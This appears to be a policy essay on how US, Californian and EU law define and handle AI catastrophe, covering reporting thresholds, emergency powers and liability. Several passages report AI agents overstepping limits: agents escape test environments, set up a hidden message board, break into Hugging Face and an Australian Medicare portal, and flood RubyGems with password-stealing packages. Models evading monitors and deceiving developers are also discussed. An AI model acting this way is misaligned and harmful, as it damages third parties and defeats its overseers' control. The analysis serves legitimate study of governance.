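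A weakness in shared mathematics is an extreme case of correlated failure. A company that uses the affected codes has followed accepted practice, so a consumer-protection case against it would probably fail. It also has no breach to announce. California's notice law covered only unencrypted information, and most other states have a similar exemption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Some of those thefts may therefore expose the data years afterwards, without anyone having had to report them.

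Governments did have one category ready, because they had spent about a decade preparing for quantum computers, which may one day break today's common codes. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published replacements, known as *post-quantum* standards. Anthropic and OpenAI report that the weaknesses do not affect these standards, so preparations for one speculative danger provided the remedy for another. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, suggested calling the new standards "post-AI".

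Enforcement of the move to quantum-resistant encryption depended on who owned the computers. The NSA oversees the security of classified and military networks, and on 2 December it told their operators to move faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for those networks must meet the new standards from 1 January. Civilian agencies have deadlines under an executive order from June. Otto gives 2030 for the whole change, whereas *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

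The government only asked private industry to hurry. Eight large technology companies publicly supported the request, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to convert their systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier plans. Anderson's argument applies directly to a small bank or a hospital, which has much less reason to rush because it would pay the whole cost of converting while its customers and trading partners shared the benefit.

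Officials also had no settled way to warn people about such a danger. The NSA called for immediate action on the same day that it and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, and some early reports confused the two findings. Bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an official who felt obliged to add that people did not need to hoard food.

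### Was the catastrophe exaggerated?

Brito and Watkins (2011) argue in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* that the talk of cyber catastrophe was threat inflation, meaning more fear than a disinterested look at the evidence would justify. They compare it to the case for invading Iraq in 2003, in which officials relied on evidence the public could not check and grouped chemical weapons with far more destructive nuclear ones. They also describe a "cyber-industrial complex" of contractors and consultants who profit from selling protection to a frightened government.

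Their main example is a report that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, prepared in 2008 for the next president. The report said that America was losing a battle in cyberspace, and cited some cases of espionage and hundreds of thousands of daily probes of Pentagon computers by outsiders. Brito and Watkins compare a probe to trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked. Spies did steal documents, but that does not show that anyone could turn off the country's electricity.

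Sales's article has a similar weakness. He opens with the 2007 cyber attack on Estonia and says the country "ground to a halt for weeks", but Estonia's largest bank lost its online service for a few hours. No cyber attack has done what Schwartau predicted 35 years ago. NotPetya, often called the costliest cyber attack in history, did less than a tenth of the damage of Hurricane Katrina.

The secrecy that Brito and Watkins complain about was just as great in December 2026. The public could not examine the weaknesses, investors were bidding up the shares of security companies, and AI companies had an interest in seeming powerful. But British officials confirmed that the discovery was real, and the two AI companies paid for an early conversion themselves, which is better evidence than a count of probes.

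The absence of a cyber catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the rule used earlier for gene-splicing experiments, 35 years without one are consistent with a yearly chance as high as 3/35, or about one in twelve. Even that estimate assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, and AI is now finding old flaws faster than people did.

Treating cyber attacks as an ordinary cost probably corrected an exaggeration about the kind of harm they do. The harm from most attacks is financial, and notices, fines and basic standards suit it. Talk of catastrophe might not have achieved more. A 2012 bill on cyber standards for critical infrastructure failed in the Senate even though its sponsors had made the standards voluntary and the defence secretary had warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" during the campaign for it.

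The same framing neglected shared software, although neither the evidence of that danger nor the case for addressing it depended on predictions of an electronic Pearl Harbor. NotPetya had already shown that an attack through a single small supplier could cause $10 billion of damage. Companies and governments now spend more than $200 billion a year on security, nearly all of it to protect their own systems, while the PHP Foundation could afford one full-time employee.

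Germany instead treats widely used free software as public infrastructure, like roads. In 2022 its government set up a fund that pays people to maintain such software. The fund supported PHP, among other projects, but the money did not prevent the October scare, because the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade and the researchers who found bugs in 2024 had judged them harmless.

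## AI catastrophe as a weapons and mass-casualty threat

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction, and the signatories had different dangers in mind. Some feared misuse, such as a terrorist getting a chatbot's help with a biological weapon. Others feared loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's direction and they cannot readily stop it.

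A slower danger could arise without a terrorist or a disobedient machine. Companies and governments may hand one decision after another to AI because it is faster or cheaper, until people have little influence over institutions that no longer need their work. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this *gradual disempowerment* in 2025.

Governments found misuse the easiest of these risks to handle because they already had laws and specialists for weapons. By late 2026 the usual American legal test for an AI catastrophe was whether one event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

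### Two institutes change their names

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cyber security, biological security and chemical weapons as examples.

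Much of the narrowing happened before the institutes got their new names, and before any minister asked for it. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They looked mostly at biology, hacking, and skill at software and AI development, because testers knew how to measure these.

The British institute also kept working on loss of control. A few months after the change, it launched a £15 million fund for research on *alignment*, getting AI systems to do what people intend. In December 2026 it reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. An institute concerned only with weapons would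 have had little reason to run that test.

The charge of narrowing applies better to the American center, though its budget may limit it as much as its instructions do. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Trahan's office, puts the center's appropriation at $15 million. A bill in June proposed $100 million a year.

### What a demonstration can show

An agency can show that a model is good at hacking by giving it a copy of a network and watching it break in. That kind of evidence persuades people who are unmoved by arguments. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the Trump administration to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Officials had spent the previous months dismissing worries about AI and national security.

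Tests help much less with harms that nobody can reproduce in a laboratory. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the available evidence is skewed, because researchers can more easily study harms that have already happened and companies choose what to disclose about their own products. Regulators who insist on strong evidence will therefore neglect some risks because they are hard to measure, however large. The three also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

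Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is a dangerous hacker and a 10 percent chance that it would escape its developer's control. A hacking test exposes nine dangerous models in ten. A test for loss of control exposes only two in ten, because a model may behave well when it can tell that someone is testing it. If neither test ever gives a false alarm and the model passes both, the remaining chance of danger is

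0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1 percent for hacking, and

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8.2 percent for loss of control.

Nobody has demonstrated either risk, so an official looking only for demonstrable risks would treat the two results alike, even though the hacking test removed most of the worry and the other test removed very little.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object to the 10 percent. They argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so the number is a guess that looks more precise than it is. A government that restricts what people may build owes them reasons they can examine. William Nordhaus raised a related objection to the dismal theorem.

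The two camps are closer on what to do next. Casper and his co-authors list 15 regulatory goals meant to help governments find and study risks, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce the uncertainty. In June 2025, a group of experts advising California's governor suggested a workable middle position in which simulations, modelling and deliberate attempts to make a system fail count as evidence, along with harms people have already suffered.

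Loss of control then became easier to demonstrate. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Anthropic later warned that its own models had also escaped from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. In November, 26 members of the House of Representatives formed an AI safety caucus, citing both cases and listing "loss of control over advanced systems" among their concerns.

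These incidents show that a model can get out, but they are little help in estimating how much damage a more capable model would do once it was out, or how likely a given model is to try. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists metrics for loss of control among the things Congress was proposing to rely on that "do not yet exist".

### California's definition, clause by clause

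In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing. It applies to *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law sets no standard for the plan, so the definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines which dangers a company has to write about.

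The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that legislators received two days before the session ended, sets out the definition. The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. "Foreseeable" is broader than "demonstrable", because people can foresee an event that has never happened. But the law sets no probability at which a risk becomes material, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

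The law counts a disaster as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in share prices does not count. Fifty is a very low number for this subject, since a single plane crash can kill more. A low threshold is useful because companies have to plan for events that they can picture and perhaps test for. However, the definition treats a risk to 51 people and a risk to all eight billion alike, so a company can satisfy the law by writing carefully about the smaller one.

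The harm must also come from a "single incident", and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyber attack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

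Serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, and prosecutors would struggle to prove what a program intended. California's legislators avoided this difficulty in the second item by borrowing acts from criminal law without requiring a guilty person. As a result, the item doesn't cover anything a person may lawfully do, such as closing a hospital or dismissing a workforce, even when an unsupervised machine does it.

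The third item addresses the fear of losing control of AI. SB 1047 did not list loss of control separately, but it had a catch-all for other grave harms of similar severity. In SB 53, legislators narrowed the definition by removing the catch-all, but made it more explicit by naming evasion of control.

Companies need not count information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, or harm that a model caused together with other software if the model's contribution was not material. The exclusion for federal activity covers most of what an army or an intelligence service might do with AI, however dangerous it is.

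Legislators weakened the bill further to satisfy its opponents, removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that do actual harm, so a developer must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury. It must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

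The law is meant to collect early evidence of loss of control, but it could easily have failed to cover the best-known case, the Hugging Face breach. Nobody died, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the agent had also deceived the company in that way.

### Three federal versions

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft uses California's numbers and most of its wording, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it leaves out the phrase "single incident". It also makes any loss of control reportable, whether or not anyone is hurt.

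People argued more about the draft's treatment of the states than about its definitions. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology warned that this ban could take effect at once, while the tests and qualified assessors would take years to develop. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet, but expected it to do more harm than good unless Congress changed the ban.

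In July, the two sponsors replaced the draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It blocks fewer state laws than the draft did, and Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, calling it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date". It also restores the phrase "single incident", adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, and adds deception of the developer to the list of reportable incidents.

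The definition would have more serious consequences in the FRONTIER Act than in California. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed assessors to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

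*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, sums up the result as "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". A developer would have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face, because three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. But the secretary could stop the model only after finding that it might soon contribute to 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in one incident. That threshold may be reasonable for a power to shut down a developer's product, but small escapes would often fall below it.

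Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had taken a broader view in September 2025. Their bill would have the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, test advanced models for the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". The definition in the text on the U.S. Congress website sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", and a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", as well as attempts at any of these.

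| | SB 53 (law, 2025) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Hawley-Blumenthal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Same | Same | None |
| Single incident | Required | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Same | Same, plus cyber | Any use as a weapon by an adversary |
| Harmless loss of control | Reportable only with deception | Reportable | Reportable | Counts as an incident |
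| Who is in charge | State emergency office | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Energy Department |

All four use 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier or advanced model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary change the definition only with congressional approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, either rule could leave those models unregulated until Congress acts.

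### A weapon plot

Suppose five members of a cult want to release nerve gas on a train, and a model corrects a mistake in their chemistry that no public source would have helped them find. If the gas could seriously injure more than 50 people, this is a catastrophic risk under California's law and both Obernolte-Trahan texts. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the least certain to cover it, because officials would have to decide whether a domestic cult is an "adversary" of the government.

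The answer is less clear if the model only found a hundred scattered facts in public papers and put them in the right order, because the finished recipe may not be available anywhere "in a substantially similar form". Such help might give a beginner everything they needed, though it would add little for a skilled chemist.

If the cult used the model to plan a truck bombing that could kill 200 people, the plot would fall outside all three versions of the catastrophe definition, because the list of weapons omits conventional explosives and people would be in charge throughout. This omission seems tolerable, since criminal law already covers bombers and a model probably adds less to a truck bomb than to a nerve agent.

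Leaving cyber weapons off the list is harder to defend. California's law covers a cyber attack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If hackers used a model to write malware as destructive as NotPetya, their supervision would take the attack outside the definition. The June draft had the same gap, and the FRONTIER Act fills it. Courts would also have to decide how much oversight is meaningful. In November 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state-backed spies had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a hacking campaign, with people stepping in for only a few decisions.

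### Two million small thefts

Now suppose a company lets a model run its online sales without supervision, and the model discovers that it earns more by charging customers for goods it never sends. It takes an average of $600 each from two million people before anybody notices. The total is

2,000,000 × $600 = $1.2 billion,

which is above the threshold, and taking money this way would be theft by false pretence if a person did it.

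The case qualifies under the June draft. Under California's law and the FRONTIER Act, the answer depends on whether two million frauds by one model count as a single incident. The company could argue that they are two million incidents of $600 each, while the state could reply that one faulty model caused them all. Insurers have fought over this kind of question for years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, juries had to decide whether the destruction of two towers by two planes was one insured event or two. Billions of dollars were at stake, and the juries gave different answers for policies with different wording.

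AI is especially likely to cause correlated failures, because millions of people can be using copies of the same model on the same day. A definition built around a single explosion or outbreak fits these failures badly.

Removing "single incident" would still leave some harms uncovered, however. If the model instead gave bad medical advice that killed one person in each of 200 towns, even the June draft would not cover it, since bad advice is neither a listed weapon nor a listed crime. Removing the phrase could also make any popular product count as a catastrophic risk over enough years, which may be why the sponsors restored it.

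### A slow handover

In the last case, a country's tax office, banks, hospitals and courts gradually move their decisions to a few AI systems. The systems follow instructions and make fewer mistakes than the staff they replace. After fifteen years nobody in the tax office remembers how to do the work, and a new government that wants to change the rules cannot do so without stopping pensions and wages.

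This meets none of the criteria in California's law or either Obernolte-Trahan text. It involves no single incident, listed weapon or crime, and the systems never evade their users' control, because the users gave it up voluntarily. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill might cover it as an erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets, although a strict reader could take the "and" to mean that all three must be eroded. The bill's remedy would still fit badly, because officials would test one model at a time while the danger came from thousands of separate decisions to buy.

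The June draft did address part of this danger in a long title on the workforce, where Obernolte and Trahan included employment forecasts for the occupations most exposed to AI, a forecasting competition and new questions for federal surveys. The title treated the fear that people might lose their influence as a shortage of labour-market statistics. The FRONTIER Act contains only the part about catastrophe, so it omits even that modest treatment. It also omits the June draft's support for people who maintain critical free software, a few months before the PHP scare showed why they needed it.

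Defenders of the narrow definition can fairly reply that an official with a 90-day emergency order cannot reverse a social trend, and that including the slow handover would give companies something vague to write about. Rules on competition, government purchasing and the right to a human decision seem better suited to the handover. The omission matters if legislators assume that a law on "catastrophic risk" covers the whole subject and so never turn to those other rules.

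### A defence for companies that talk to each other

The broadest congressional definition of loss of control in 2026 was in a proposal about antitrust law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, would create an AI version of the 2015 antitrust exemption for sharing cyber warnings. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a nearly identical amendment to the Senate's defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026).

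The amendments cover weapons, damage to infrastructure, and any potential for AI to "substantially reduce" the ability of its developer, its user or a government to monitor it, contain it or turn it off. They also cover AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to one of those results. They set no minimum number of casualties. On a broad reading, even the slow handover would qualify, because the tax office can no longer switch its system off.

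The bills from Latta and the two senators also went much further than the 2015 law. They would let companies agree to delay or limit the training or release of a model, provided the companies first told the attorney general (and, in the House version, the Federal Trade Commission). A joint pause would be an unusual result for a law modelled on the exchange of computer virus warnings. AI developers have to worry about antitrust law, unlike the biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974, who were not yet commercial rivals.

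The sponsors could use a broad definition because the amendments would not require anyone to do anything. They would give companies a defence in court, which companies have no reason to oppose even if it covers too much. When a definition leads to audits, fines or shutdowns, opponents try to narrow it, as happened to SB 53. Sharing would also remain voluntary, so a developer could keep an escape secret.

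AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records that members of Congress introduced the idea as a separate bill in both chambers on 23 July, with co-sponsors from both parties in the House. Roll Call reported in June that a long-term renewal of the law the bill imitates had stalled, partly because some members objected to the cyber security agency, CISA. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would also have renewed that law.

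### Who owns the subject

Congress had not passed any of these federal proposals by late November 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still pending there in early September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the committee to take it up that month and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach.

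Another group in the House set out a different plan on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, describes a future bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It would also let states pass stricter laws, which the FRONTIER Act would largely prevent. Loss of control was now an argument for legislation, as Jacobs justified the plan by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

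In September, Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating an AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were considering requiring developers to design against catastrophic risks and allowing the government to block a release. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The negotiators disagreed mainly over who would run the tests. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

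The choice of committee can decide how AI catastrophe is categorized before anyone drafts a definition. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department and therefore CAISI, which works on tests and technical standards. Giving the work to the Department of Energy would put it among people who spend their careers on nuclear weapons. Some senators would prefer a new committee, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, called for a bipartisan select committee on AI in late September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

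The idea became more important after the November elections, when Democrats won control of the Senate and had to choose a majority leader. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes the party's debate over the fastest way to set limits on AI. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen asking for a plan ready on the first day and a select committee with "power and resources".

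The letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) narrows its subject within a page. Hickenlooper starts with young people's careers, farmers' water, extreme inequality, war, blackouts and terrorism, but when he turns to what the next leader should do, the dangers he names are cyber attacks and biological threats. However, he adds that the Senate should consider banning AI systems that improve themselves, to stop them from advancing "beyond our ability to control them".

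He proposed that the select committee "complement" the existing ones. The House took this approach to climate change in 2007, when it created a select committee on energy independence and global warming that could hold hearings but not send bills to the floor. The Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the climate bill that the House passed in 2009, and a new majority abolished the select committee in 2011. A similar AI committee in the Senate could spend months examining the slow loss of human influence, but the Commerce Committee would still write the legal definition of catastrophe.

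## AI catastrophe as a product defect or an unpaid cost

The European Union regulates AI through its product safety law, which also covers lifts, toys and medical devices. Others treat AI catastrophe as an externality and want developers to pay for the harm their models cause. Both approaches had an early test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers.

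### How Europe regulates a product

Take a company that makes a surgical robot guided by AI. Under European product law, it has to

1. state the robot's *intended purpose*, such as removing gallbladders;
2. work out what could go wrong when surgeons use the robot for that purpose or misuse it in foreseeable ways, and reduce those risks;
3. show that the robot meets the legal requirements, if necessary by passing an outside inspection (a *conformity assessment*);
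4. attach the CE mark and offer the robot for sale, which lawyers call *placing it on the market*; and
5. watch for accidents, report serious ones and recall the robot if it proves dangerous.

The later steps depend on the first. An inspector can test the robot because she knows what it is for.

The AI Act of 2024 applies much the same steps to AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official outline of the law, describes bans on nine practices and strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications. Most of the high-risk duties have not started. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment in July delayed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The duties for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices start in August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

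### Models without a purpose

The Commission drafted the Act before ChatGPT existed. The maker of a chatbot cannot name its intended purpose, because customers use the same model to write poems, plan holidays and look for flaws in software. Legislators therefore added a section on *general-purpose AI models*, with extra duties for models that pose *systemic risk*. The Act still defines this risk partly by its effect on a market. It is a risk specific to the most capable models that has "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, rights or "society as a whole".

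The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum number of deaths. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, names four systemic risks: cyber attack, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must test for these risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The July amendment did not delay these duties.

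The code also requires a developer to assign people within the company to oversee systemic risks, take responsibility for them, monitor them and check that the controls work, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Bank regulators make similar demands.

Critics still think the product category is the wrong starting point. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that product law assumes either a user who misused a tool or a maker who sold a bad one, and that an autonomous agent may fit neither description. He adds that product rules miss models that companies use only internally. He would rather regulate the companies, and the data and computing power that go into the models. Both objections came up in July 2026.

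### What happened at Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers, many without internet access. The agents found they could leave notes for one another in an internal software store and reach the internet through it.

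A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The test required models to break into software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these went looking for the answers online. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of servers and took some private data. Many already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade the test. The attack did not improve their scores.

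Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on the 19th, traced the attack to its own agents the next day and said so publicly on the 21st. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", though the damage was small. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, calls the loss of data "fairly benign".

### Was it a serious incident?

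Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. But the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and legislators did not adapt the definition when they added models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law and AI, applies it to Hugging Face:

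| What the incident must lead to | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to someone's health | Nobody was hurt |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law |
| A breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Nothing serious enough on the public record |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | The agents damaged nothing physical |

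"Property" in this definition appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, a kitchen fire caused by an AI-controlled oven would count as a serious incident, but about 700 AI agents breaking into a company would not.

The Commission had noticed the problem and wrote in its guidelines that serious incidents also include serious cyber security breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". One of its examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers. LawAI reasons that if such a breach can include a model's theft of itself, it can also include an attack by a model. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

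The other difficulty is that the Act applies mainly to models on the European market, and the model that did most of the damage was never for sale. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, copying some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, the day before the agents found passwords for Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident under the Act, because the Act covers incidents that a model leads to "directly or indirectly". The duty to report the incident would have been more doubtful if OpenAI had released Sol a month later, even though the agents would have been just as dangerous.

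OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public code library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. LawAI suspects this was partly because of legal uncertainty. The rules' poor fit may therefore have deprived regulators of a warning two months before the larger attack, though the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August and might not have acted on the warning.

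In October the AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

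Legal experts doubt that the Act applies here, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. That would treat an escape as a failure of risk assessment, which sounds trivial, but it would let officials impose a fine without proving that the escape hurt anyone.

### The Medicare portal

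Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from documents that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

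OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the message nearly 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

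Officials could also treat the incident as a data breach, an older category with clear rules. Under Australian privacy law, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. Here that duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so there was probably nobody to notify. Breach law deals mainly with what data the intruder saw, and much less with the more worrying fact that an agent with an ordinary research task broke into a government server when it could not get the data legitimately.

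Few firm duties would apply if either break-in happened again today:

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to report serious incidents | Doubtful from the Act's wording, likely on the Commission's reading | Similar doubts, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the model deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Same |
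| Data-breach notices | Hugging Face's duty, if the agents exposed personal data | Services Australia's duty, if the agent exposed personal data |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Immediate disclosure, with no stated penalty | Same |

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the White House made its demand after Anthropic disclosed another incident. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents, and the Australian government plans a dedicated AI law in 2027.

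### Sending the developer the bill

Treating AI catastrophe as an externality, or unpaid cost, avoids some of the problems of treating it as a product defect, because it doesn't require identifying an intended purpose or a date of sale. But nobody can charge a developer for each unit of danger in a model. Liability instead makes the company pay after the harm has happened, so a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent it.

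Under the usual rule, *negligence*, the victim has to show that the company was careless. The alert of 27 June would be valuable evidence in such a case. Under *strict liability*, the company pays even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is responsible for anyone it injures. Strict liability is attractive for AI because a court would not have to decide how careful a developer ought to be, which is difficult when neither the industry nor its critics agree on which precautions are adequate.

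Europe has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. From 9 December 2026, revised rules extend it to software, including AI. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), written for small Austrian businesses, compares a software maker's new position to a kettle manufacturer's. A maker that still controls its software can also be liable for failing to supply security updates. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

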